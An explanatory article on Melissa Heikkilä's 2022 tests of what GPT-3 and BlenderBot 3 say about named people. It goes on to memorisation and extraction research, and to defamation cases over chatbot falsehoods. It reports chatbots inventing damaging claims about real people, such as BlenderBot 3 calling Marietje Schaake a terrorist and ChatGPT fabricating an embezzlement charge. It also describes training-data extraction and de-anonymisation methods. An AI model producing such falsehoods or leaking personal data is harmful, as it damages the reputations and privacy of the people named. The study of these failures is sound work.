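# Melissa Heikkilä's 2022 reporting on what language models know about people

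## What Heikkilä asked GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3, and what they answered

Melissa Heikkilä covered artificial intelligence for MIT Technology Review in 2022. She had earlier reported on AI policy for POLITICO in London and Brussels, according to her Slush conference biography, *Melissa Heikkilä*.

On 31 August 2022 the magazine published her article "What does GPT-3 'know' about me?". It was about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and so can write text. Much of the text they learn from comes from the public internet, where people have been leaving information about themselves for decades. Heikkilä wanted to find out what information such models had about her and how somebody could misuse it. She tried OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot 3.

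Few people had used a language model at that point. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, on 30 November 2022. *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets* (Winograd, 2023) reports that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users within about two months.

### The two models

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text came from a filtered copy of the web, with books and Wikipedia added. OpenAI described the mixture in outline but did not release the text, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a particular page about a person.

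At first only a few testers could use GPT-3. OpenAI then sold access through an API, which lets other software send text to the model and get text back, and dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, according to XinReality's wiki entry *GPT-3*. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, wrote in *The Playground is Open* (7 December 2022) that OpenAI had opened the "Playground", a web page for typing prompts to GPT-3, and its chat functions to the general public only the week before. ChatGPT launched within days of that, so EPIC was probably referring to its launch. In August 2022, people could most likely sign up and question GPT-3, but most had never done so.

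Meta's counterpart to GPT-3 was OPT-175B, a model of the same size that Meta offered to researchers on request. Meta trained OPT-175B further to make BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that can also search the internet. In August 2022, Meta put the chatbot online as a public demonstration for adults in the United States.

### How a model arrives at a statement about a person

GPT-3 has no file on anybody. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. For a prompt *p*, the probability of a whole answer made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is therefore a product:

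P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *p*) = P(*w*₁ | *p*) × P(*w*₂ | *p*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *p*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

No term in that product measures whether the answer is true. An answer gets a high probability when it resembles what tended to follow similar passages in the text the model learned from (its training data). The software usually picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers. An early pick also constrains everything after it, because the rest of the answer has to fit an opening such as "she is a Finnish".

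A language model can produce a sentence about a named person in several ways. One is memorisation, where the model retains specific content from its training data and can later reproduce it. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) reported in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, completed a snippet of web text with one man's real work address, email, and phone and fax numbers.

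Language models can also hallucinate, which means producing fluent statements that are false or have no source. *When AI thinks you're dead*, an article in Prospect, describes how its writer repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his own biography. The answers listed degrees he did not have, usually a master's from Harvard and sometimes a doctorate from MIT. He had taught at both universities, so the errors were based on something true, which is a large part of why such errors are hard to spot.

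A model can also infer details such as a person's native language from their name, without any record of the person. One user asked GPT-3 about an Estonian politician whose name brought up about 33,000 Google results. GPT-3 described him as a software developer from Estonia. It most likely inferred the country from the sound of his name and made up the job.

These routes overlap, and the finished sentence doesn't show which one produced it, so a reader can't tell a lucky guess from a memorized fact.

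### Heikkilä, Honan and the man with the handle

Heikkilä asked GPT-3, "Who is Melissa Heikkilä?" The first answer described her accurately, which startled her. Later answers described other people with the same name, as Heikkilä is a common surname in Finland. She concluded that she was little known online.

That conclusion is reasonable, and the mechanics above suggest how the drift could happen. Reporters' bylines appear next to news articles all over the web, so a model has some chance of connecting a reporter's name with journalism. Beyond that, there may be little text about this Heikkilä and much more about others, which could lead the model to give details about people who share her surname. But the model might instead have stored more about her than her questions brought out, and she couldn't tell from her test which explanation was right.

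She then asked the same about her editor, Mat Honan. The output mixed true and false statements about him, and also covered his family and ways to contact him.

Honan could tell the true details from the false at a glance, but a stranger could not, and each correct detail would make the wrong ones next to it more believable. Invented contact details can also do harm, since a made-up phone number may well belong to somebody else. A program that continues text plausibly will tend to produce digits when asked for a phone number, whether or not its training data included the right ones.

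Two months earlier, in June 2022, a user reported that GPT-3 had given his real name in response to his online handle. This is only one anecdote, but it is better evidence of where the output came from than the answers about Heikkilä. A program can infer that a person with a Finnish name is Finnish, but it can hardly infer a full name from an arbitrary handle unless the handle gives it away. The simplest explanation is that a page in the training data showed the man's handle and name together, and quite possibly he had put them there himself.

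Later systems can identify people without such a page. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* describes a study from ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, in which language models combined information from across the internet to identify the people behind accounts on various platforms. The study's author told CyberScoop he was "very worried". Identifying people this way relies more on inference than recall, and deleting one revealing page would not prevent it.

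### The privacy argument

Heikkilä used these small tests to make a wider argument about privacy, and the computer scientist Florian Tramèr was among those who warned of the risk. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, drew a comparison with Google Street View. Google launched Street View in 2007 with photographs of whoever was in the street, and began to blur faces and number plates only after people complained. King also asked BlenderBot 3 the question that led it to make a false claim about the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 313* records.

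The comparison with Street View holds up well for data collection. In both cases a company gathered, at enormous scale and without asking, what anyone could already have seen. It holds up less well for repair. Google can find a photograph and blur a face in it, but a language model spreads what it has learned over billions of numbers, and no single number holds the sentence about Honan. Winograd argues that the permanence of these data imprints undermines core privacy rights. Street View's pictures also showed things that had happened, whereas a language model can make things up about a person, so the comparison, if anything, understates the problem with language models.

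Training a language model on text can raise privacy concerns even if the text was already public. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that language models cannot determine the context or sensitivity of text. People write for particular audiences. Someone who wrote a post for forty members of a hobby forum may still object to its appearing in an answer to an employer, even though a crawler could reach it. Winograd finds that American law gives people little protection once their information is in public training data. She proposes that developers prioritize text whose writers intended it for the public, and that people get a period in which to opt out before sensitive nonpublic information is used for training.

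The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes job titles as well as medical records, and information still counts if it is on a public web page. False information counts too, because otherwise the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would have nothing to apply to.

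Pandit (2023), a researcher at Dublin City University, cited Heikkilä's article on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. He sees little difference between a model and a search engine if both return what he once posted on a forum. But he wrote that the GDPR would apply "substantially" when a model summarises or infers, for example by stating what he is interested in rather than listing the topics he has posted about. The GDPR's definition of personal data makes no such distinction, since a retrieved post relates to him as much as an inferred interest does, but the distinction seems about right as a guide to what people mind. Pandit also objected to leaving individuals to find out for themselves what a model holds on them, which is more or less what Heikkilä had been doing. He wanted providers to take on that burden.

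The companies had been aware of the problem for some time. In 2021 OpenAI was building a content filter to stop GPT-3 from inadvertently revealing people's personal information, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database. A filter of this sort checks the text on its way out and leaves the model as it was. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) had gone further back, to the training. The most straightforward remedy, Google wrote, is not to train on problematic data at all, and it admitted that this can be difficult in practice. It also pointed to differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise so that the finished model hardly depends on any single record. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record. Training *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

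P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

With a small ε, one page about a person barely changes the output. But if *k* pages carry the same fact, the bound on their joint effect loosens to e^(*k*ε). At ε = 1, one page can shift a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten pages can shift it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest for people who appear on one page and weakest for those who appear on many. It also doesn't prevent hallucination, because an invented fact has no record to protect.

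### What a handful of prompts can establish

Heikkilä tried a few prompts about a few people. She did not repeat them systematically or test invented names for comparison. That is reasonable for a magazine article. One false statement about Honan is enough to show that GPT-3 can produce them, and the subject of a damaging falsehood may not care how rare it is.

A single answer shows little about how often a model makes a statement. If the statement appears in the only answer anyone has sampled, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, if five answers omit a person's home address, the model could still give the address as much as 45% of the time. It takes about 300 such answers to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

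This matters because GPT-3 was erratic. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Gary Smith, a critic of AI, describes asking the model the same question four times and getting four contradictory answers. When the question was asked again later, the answers were different again. So a test on a single afternoon gives only one sample of the model's answers, and its owner may also be changing the model in the meantime.

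Repeating the questions would have shown Heikkilä how often a model gave an answer, but not where the answer came from. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the Prospect writer degrees that were false, which suggests that a model can keep making the same statement without having read it anywhere.

Testing GPT-3 with invented names would have helped more. Suppose, for illustration, that it calls a person with a made-up Finnish name a journalist in one answer out of ten, and does so in nine out of ten for a Finnish journalist who appears in its training data. A correct first answer then multiplies the odds in favour of memorisation by nine. If it calls the made-up people journalists half the time, the same answer multiplies the odds by less than two. Anyone could have obtained real figures by entering fifty invented names. Without those figures, the answer that startled Heikkilä could have been either memorised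 or a good guess.

BlenderBot 3 could search the internet, so a true statement from it might have come from a page it had just fetched, without any memorisation. Tracing an answer's origin for certain would require searching the training data, which only OpenAI could do for GPT-3. Pandit had been investigating whether GPT models give out personal data since GPT-3 was announced. In January 2023, Pandit still called the answer inconclusive and cited Heikkilä's article as having found the same.

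## Measurements of what models say about named people

Researchers can test three claims in Heikkilä's article: that language models hold personal details from their training data, that little-known people are safer, and, in Florian Tramèr's view, that the problem grows with model size. Good evidence of memorisation existed before she wrote, but most of the evidence about ordinary people came later, and much of what models get right about these people looks like guesswork.

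### Copied text in GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of about 200 words each. They used the probability GPT-2 assigned to each passage to pick out 1,800 that looked copied, and OpenAI searched the training data for matches. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data.

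"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" identified 604 passages that GPT-2 had memorized from its training data. They made up a third of the passages inspected, but only 0.1% of everything GPT-2 wrote for the study. Wallace and colleagues, who worked on the study, call 0.1% a very conservative estimate, and nobody inspected the other 598,200 passages. Of the 604 memorized passages, 46 named individuals, not counting news stories. Another 32 gave contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

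Having few personal details online did not reliably protect people. GPT-2 completed one man's phone and fax numbers, which appeared on only six web pages. It also reproduced six usernames from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. Some of the text it copied had since disappeared from the web.

GPT-2 sometimes combined unrelated pieces of memorised text. In one passage about a real murder, it used names from its training data but added an accusation that was not in that data, naming the victim of an unrelated crime as the culprit.

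The output also depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers found 273 of the copied passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text, but it didn't reliably reproduce any of them when given the same snippet again. It did reproduce nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text leading up to the copied part. So a few short questions, like the ones Heikkilä asked, can easily miss something a model has stored.

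### Whether larger models hold more

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of model size using web links that one training document repeated different numbers of times. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none of them. Google reported a tenfold difference between these two models in one experiment.

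GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to memorise more. They got it to recite about 240 words of a Harry Potter novel before its first mistake. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found the same link between size and memorisation in later models. They also showed that ChatGPT could reproduce training text, although it had at first seemed to memorise almost none.

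These experiments measured copied text, and a model can hold a fact about somebody without copying a sentence. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measured facts. He built a set of test sentences called WikiMem from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and picked 200 people from it, half of them well known and half less so. For each person he tested occupation, languages, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, and checked whether a model rated the true value above 100 alternatives. The rates for the lesser-known half were:

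| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 6.9, 12 | 4.4%, 11.7%, 9.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8, 30 | 11.7%, 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 8, 70 | 22.4%, 18.7% |
| Mistral | 7, 24 | 13.5%, 6.9% |

The smallest model held few facts, but beyond a few billion parameters the rate fell as models grew in three of the four families and rose only in Qwen3. Staufer found that larger models were more certain of the facts they held but did not necessarily hold more of them. He suspects that the larger Mistral model was trained on filtered or deduplicated text.

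If he is right, developers have more influence over the problem than Tramèr's warning about size suggests. Tramèr had also argued for better training data. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues recommended curating datasets more carefully, and Brown, Tramèr and colleagues wanted developers to train on text produced for public use.

Memorisation rates were higher for well-known people than for lesser-known people in every model. In the smaller LLaMA model, the rates were 38.8% and 22.4%. The levels depend on how strictly one counts. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any one of its 11 wordings worked, the rate for well-known people in that model rose above 80%. Even the lesser-known people in his study had Wikidata entries, which most people do not.

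### How to probe a closed model

WikiMem works on models that anyone can download, because it needs the probability of a whole sentence written by the tester. Commercial chat models only give probabilities for text they produce, and some give none. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method to such models and presents LMP2, a browser tool that people can use to check their own names. The tool covers 50 properties, from eye colour to criminal convictions.

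For Harry Potter's residence, for example, the tool starts with up to five wordings, such as "Harry Potter's residence is" and "Harry Potter lives in". It cuts the true value, Hogwarts, down to its first two letters and asks the model to complete "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". It does the same with 20 random openings, such as "Po", which the model may complete as "Poland". These answers serve as alternatives to Hogwarts.

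Some answers are likely for anybody, so the tool also asks about "this person". The prompt "This person's residence is Ho" may lead to "Holland" or "Honduras". Where the model gives out probabilities, the adjusted score of a value *v* is

score(*v*) = log P(*v* | Harry Potter) − log P(*v* | this person).

Suppose "Hogwarts" has a probability of 0.6 after Harry Potter's name and 0.001 after "this person". Its score is ln 600, or about 6.4. If "England" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, it scores about 0.4, because the name makes it only 1.5 times as likely.

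For a property with *n* true values, the tool needs *n* + 20 prompts per wording, one for each true value and one for each random opening. It uses five wordings, so the total is 5(*n* + 20) prompts. Harry Potter has one residence, so testing that property takes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 prompts.

The tool then ranks the answers, mainly by how often each one came up, and calculates a confidence score. The score is high when the prompts mostly lead to the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the country code of the United States, for phone numbers. For the websites on which a person has an account, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the selected answers were right.

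### Famous people and invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on eight models, with 100 famous people and 100 names they had made up. Heikkilä's test lacked this comparison. Confidence was consistently higher for the famous people, although the gap was small for some models.

They measured accuracy for the famous people with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true values that it finds):

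F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a woman has had two employers and a model names only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. Mean F1 was about 0.48 for the five larger commercial models and 0.22 for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Grok-3 scored highest, at 0.54. The groups differ in training as well as size, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size. The scoring was also sometimes harsh. For example, GPT-5 lost a point for "doctorate" because the database had "Doctor of Philosophy".

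Dates of birth are the clearest sign that the models memorized facts about people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, whereas a random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries.

### GPT-4o and 303 EU residents

In the main study, 303 residents of 19 EU countries each entered their own name, three properties of their choice and the true values. The tool then queried GPT-4o, and participants judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct. The table gives some of the results and how often participants said the detail was online.

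| Property | Top guess correct | Detail online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 83.6% | 44.3% |
| Native language | 76.8% | 66.1% |
| Eye colour | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Academic degree | 17.4% | 87.0% |
| Occupation | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Date of birth | 4.4% | 48.9% |
| Height | 0% | 19.1% |

The 45% figure depends a lot on what people chose to ask. Sex or gender, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour account for over 60% of the correct guesses. If everyone had asked about their jobs and birthdays, it would have been far lower.

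Staufer and Morehouse also report that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 properties. One is the number of people the participant has killed, presumably zero, which GPT-4o got right for seven of eight people. Another is awards received, which only three people picked.

GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the others. Part of this gap comes from sex or gender, which is easy to guess and usually online. Without it, the figures are roughly 52% and 30%, assuming that GPT-4o guessed it equally well whether or not it was online. The remaining gap may come from memory.

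Accuracy was also higher for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background (50.3%) than for those who thought it did not (28.4%). It differed little between rare names (45.6%) and common names (50.0%). If GPT-4o were mostly recalling facts about particular people, accuracy should have been higher for rare names, because there would be fewer namesakes to confuse.

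The results for jobs and degrees are also evidence against recall. Over 80% of the participants who asked about them said the information was online, but GPT-4o got most of it wrong. Being little known does seem to protect people here, since GPT-4o could give the birthdays of most famous people but of hardly any participants.

### Memory, inference and hints

A high score can be hard to interpret. For example, GPT-4o gave the correct sexual orientation for 51 of 61 people (83.6%). If 85% of them were heterosexual, a program that always answered "heterosexual" would have done slightly better without using their names. The score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o's training data included anything about them. A correct answer for a gay participant would be more informative, but there were probably too few gay participants to conclude much.

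Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o was also fairly accurate for less common traits, such as blue eyes, which a program that always guessed brown would miss. They call this analysis exploratory, and some of its groups contain only one person.

The probe may have helped GPT-4o with those traits, because five of the 105 prompts contain the first two letters of the true answer. The random openings always include a vowel, so they are never "Bl", "Br" or "Gr". A prompt about eye colour therefore ends in "Bl" only if the participant's true answer starts that way, and almost any model would complete it as "blue". The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it, since the ranking depends mostly on how often an answer appears.

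In a check on famous people, Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random openings from 0 to 50, and the share of facts that counted as memorised stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%. This suggests the result depends mostly on the prompts with the true opening. Those prompts cannot explain everything, because the same hint should have revealed handedness, which GPT-4o got right for only one participant in 17. Running the test with the openings of another participant's answers would show how much the hints matter.

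LMP2 also does not correct for what a model can infer from a name alone. WikiMem had subtracted the score for similar-looking names, such as "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe", which removes some of these inferences. LMP2 subtracts only the score for "this person", so a model that links all Portuguese surnames with speaking Portuguese will do well on Portuguese participants.

Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method cannot separate memory from generalisation. They argue that what matters to the person concerned is that the model keeps attaching a claim to their name. This is reasonable as far as harm goes, but anyone who wants to stop the model from repeating the claim still needs to know where it comes from.

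### What the participants thought

Participants said that 87% of the outputs were not privacy violations, called 4% violations, and were unsure about the rest. Even among GPT-4o's correct outputs, they called only 5% violations. Yet 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

The low number of violations partly reflects what people asked about. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, the properties that caused most concern were phone number, residence and medical condition. The 303 participants could choose which properties to ask about, and fewer than 3% picked phone number and fewer than 3% picked medical condition. Many asked about hair colour instead and did not mind the model guessing it. Sexual orientation bothered people more, and six of the 61 who asked about it called the output a violation.

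People can also be unbothered by one harmless guess and still want control over the next one. Participants who wanted erasure or correction often said that the data belonged to them, or worried about misuse and mistakes. But saying yes in a survey takes little effort, so 72% is probably well above the share who would ever file a request. The samples were also mostly young and male, and came from a website that pays people to take part in studies.

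### Models that search, and models that guess

GPT-4o had no web search in the LMP2 study. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested it with and without search on 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. None of the facts it gave about them were accurate without search, compared with about 71% with search and about 92% with search and extra reasoning.

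The 0% is compatible with the 45% in the LMP2 study because Chen and colleagues let the model come up with facts, while the LMP2 researchers gave hints and asked about set properties, many with only a few likely values. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4o remembered very little about people who were not famous.

When a model can search the web, it hardly matters whether it has memorized anything about a person. Having little information online can then protect a little-known person, but these researchers had a lot, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. Search did not make every model reliable. DeepSeek V3 could also search, but only about 3% of its facts were accurate.

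A model without the facts can also decline to answer. In the test without search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and GPT-4o only 10%. DeepSeek V3 never refused, and made about three claims per person, none of them accurate. With search turned on, Qwen3 Coder stopped refusing altogether, though only about 8% of its claims were accurate.

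## BlenderBot 3's false claim about Marietje Schaake, and defamation law

BlenderBot 3 could also search the web, but it still falsely called Marietje Schaake a terrorist. Schaake had spent ten years as a Dutch member of the European Parliament, and by 2022 she was international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. That August, her Stanford colleague Jennifer King asked the chatbot, "Who is a terrorist?" It replied that this depended on who you ask, and added, "According to some governments and two international organizations, Maria Renske Schaake is a terrorist." It then described her political career correctly.

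The exchange soon appeared on Twitter, where Schaake marvelled that the answer was her rather than Bin Laden or the Unabomber. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 August in one field and 25 August in another. Heikkilä's article came out about a week later.

Press accounts differ slightly on who found the claim and how. The Daily Dot, in *'AI cannot be an excuse'*, credited King and reported that Schaake heard about it from her. The New York Times, in *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023), quoted the question without naming the colleague who asked it. Heikkilä described the accusation as unprompted. These accounts are compatible because King asked about terrorists but did not mention Schaake. The answer would be less surprising if she had asked whether Schaake was a terrorist.

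### How BlenderBot 3 built a reply

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe how Meta's chatbot worked. One language model carried out every step except the web search itself, and a code in its input told it which step to perform:

1. It decided from the latest message whether to search the web. Meta had trained this step partly on collections of factual questions, all marked as needing a search, so King's question probably triggered one.
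2. It wrote a search query.
3. The search engine Mojeek returned a set of documents or snippets.
4. The model produced a short "knowledge response" from them. In the training examples this text was always copied from a document, to discourage the model from making things up.
5. It composed the reply from the conversation, the copied text and anything relevant it had stored from earlier in the chat.

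If the model used neither a search nor its stored notes, it picked a name or noun phrase from the conversation and based its reply on that.

The copying in step 4 was a sensible precaution, but nothing forced the reply in step 5 to agree with the copied text. The model could still add something from its training data or attach a fact to the wrong person.

A separate safety classifier and a list of keywords then screened the reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if they flagged it. Meta had trained the classifier on toxic comments and hostile conversations, so it could recognise insults but not check facts. A calmly worded sentence about governments and international organisations could easily pass.

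### Two explanations

Heikkilä suggested that an op-ed by Schaake might have linked her name to terrorism. This is plausible, since the article could have been in the training data or come up in a search for "terrorist", but it does not explain the wording very well. Schaake told The New York Times that she rarely uses her full name, and newspapers normally print the name a writer goes by. Full names and career summaries like the one that followed are more typical of encyclopedia entries. The phrase "some governments and two international organizations" resembles a description of an armed group that only some countries list as terrorist.

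Meta said the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into an incorrect sentence. That fits the wording better, and GPT-2 had mixed up two crimes in a similar way. But Meta's explanation would fit most false statements about real people, and it doesn't explain why the model named Schaake. The op-ed could also have been one of the two pieces of information.

The chatbot's interface could have settled much of this, because users could click on a reply to see the search query, the document the model selected and the text it extracted. If King's reply came from the op-ed, Heikkilä was probably right. If it came from a page about armed groups that did not mention Schaake, the model must have supplied her name from its training data.

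Meta also released the model's weights, so researchers could test the explanations without King's record. They could ask the question many times, giving the model a page about terrorism and a biography of Schaake, and then swap in another politician's biography. If the model started calling the other politician a terrorist, it was mixing up its documents, and if it kept naming Schaake, it had learned the link during training.

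### Meta's defence and Schaake's objections

When the Daily Dot asked about the claim, Meta pointed to a blog post by Joelle Pineau, its managing director of fundamental AI research. Pineau had written it about two weeks before King's exchange, after BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. She argued that public demonstrations are important for building robust chatbots, as Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations to improve BlenderBot 3.

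Meyer thought this was fair, and it has some merit, since a small team of testers would probably never have found the claim about Schaake. But Schaake, unlike the people who used BlenderBot 3, had not agreed to take part. She told The Daily Dot that society "is not a pool of people to experiment on", and called for independent oversight and quality thresholds before companies release such products.

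Meta also sent the Daily Dot a screenshot in which BlenderBot 3 said that Schaake was not a terrorist but a member of parliament in the Netherlands. The chatbot still got her job wrong, as she was a former member of the European Parliament. The reply suggests that Meta had asked about her by name, which is an easier test than King's open question. When the Daily Dot tried to recreate King's conversation, the chatbot declined to answer. Meta may have blocked the topic, or the safety check may only have stopped that one reply. Later updates seemed to fix the problem, and Meta closed the BlenderBot project in June 2023.

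Schaake worried more about other people than about herself. Her public profile made it easy to show that she was not a terrorist, but someone less known might have no such proof. For people living under repression, she said, a false claim about their opinions or sexual orientation could be disastrous. She is right that less known people have a harder time correcting the record, but in an American court fame can be a disadvantage, because public figures have to prove more than private people do.

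Schaake did not consider suing Meta. She told The New York Times that she generally disdains lawsuits and would not have known where to start.

### Would the claim count as defamation?

Defamation means communicating to others a false statement that harms a person's reputation. The details vary by country, but King and Meta were both in California, so American law is the natural place to start.

An insult or a vague opinion is usually not defamatory. BlenderBot 3's answer began with a hedge but included a factual claim that anyone could check, that particular kinds of bodies had classified Schaake as a terrorist. Attributing an accusation to someone else does not generally protect the person who repeats it, and in this case apparently nobody had made the accusation.

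The reply gave Schaake's full name and described her career correctly. Those details made the false claim worse because they made clear that it was about her and not someone else with the same name.

Defamation requires that a claim be communicated to at least one person other than its subject, and King read this one. Many more people saw it on Twitter, but mostly as an example of a chatbot's mistake.

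Falsity is the easiest element of defamation to establish here. Schaake had never used violence for political ends and could think of no group that would call her a terrorist.

American courts often presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a serious crime. But King knew Schaake, and there is no sign that King or anyone else believed the chatbot, so a claim for substantial damages would have been weak.

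To prove fault, a private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Schaake would probably count as a public figure, at least on political subjects. Probably nobody at Meta knew about the sentence before King saw it, so proving actual malice would have been her biggest obstacle. Her case would have been stronger if she had complained and Meta had let the chatbot keep repeating the claim.

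Meta is the obvious candidate for publisher, since it built the model, ran the website and displayed the reply. A chatbot cannot be sued, and King only asked a question. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others provide. This protection might have helped Meta if BlenderBot 3 had copied the accusation from a web page, but it would be harder to invoke for a sentence that Meta's own model composed.

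Meta had also warned that the chatbot was "likely to make untrue or offensive statements", as Input reported in *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot*. Such a warning can reduce the harm by making readers less likely to believe a claim, but it also shows that the company knew its product would produce false statements about somebody. The warning reaches only the person using the chatbot, and a screenshot can circulate without it. Schaake also never agreed to the terms. Courts in Germany and the United States have since disagreed about how much such warnings matter.

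### What courts have decided

The Hamburg Regional Court in Germany (LG Hamburg, 2025) ruled on a reply by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025, Grok's account on X answered a user with a list of organisations described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

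On 23 September the court banned xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It reasoned that ordinary readers would take the statement as fact, especially as Grok described its answers as fact-based. It held xAI responsible even though an AI had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there.

The ruling is a limited precedent. The court issued a preliminary injunction without a hearing. xAI had to support the claim because it was damaging, but submitted nothing on whether it was true. Grok had also posted publicly, whereas BlenderBot 3 answered one person. The court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, aimed at German users and about a German association. Meta had restricted BlenderBot 3 to the United States, so Schaake would have found it harder to bring a similar case in Europe.

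A court in the US state of Georgia had reached a very different result in May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT did this correctly when he pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it first responded that it could not open documents, but after he kept trying, it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

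The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, OpenAI had warned about errors, and Riehl knew that the chatbot made things up.
- Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice that he needed to prove as a public figure. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make false statements, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.
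- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

All three grounds would have weakened a claim by Schaake. But the first depends heavily on Riehl being unusually well placed to spot the error, unlike an employer who asks about a job applicant and believes the answer. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little point in bringing them. He also notes that the court judged OpenAI's care by an industry standard that OpenAI largely sets. But he considered the lawsuit so weak that others can learn only a limited amount from it.

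The conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who sued Google in October 2025, may have a stronger claim. He alleges that its chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*), so it can proceed, but Starbuck still has to prove his claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

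One of those questions is whether Google deliberately biased its model against Starbuck, as he says the chatbot told him. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence had come in, that the chatbot could examine its own programming. The chatbot's statement looks like very weak evidence of malice, because a model can produce a false account of its own design as easily as a false accusation of a crime. Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely said he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but he dropped that case.

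The ruling closest to Schaake's situation came from Munich. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The answer in Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, was yes. The summary included accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and hid behind changing names. It mixed in information about other companies, much as Meta said BlenderBot 3 had combined two unrelated facts. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

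When the publisher complained on 2 February, Google referred it to an online form. The publisher said a search still produced a similar summary eight days later. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court, banned most of the disputed claims in preliminary proceedings. Google had changed the summary by then, and the new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

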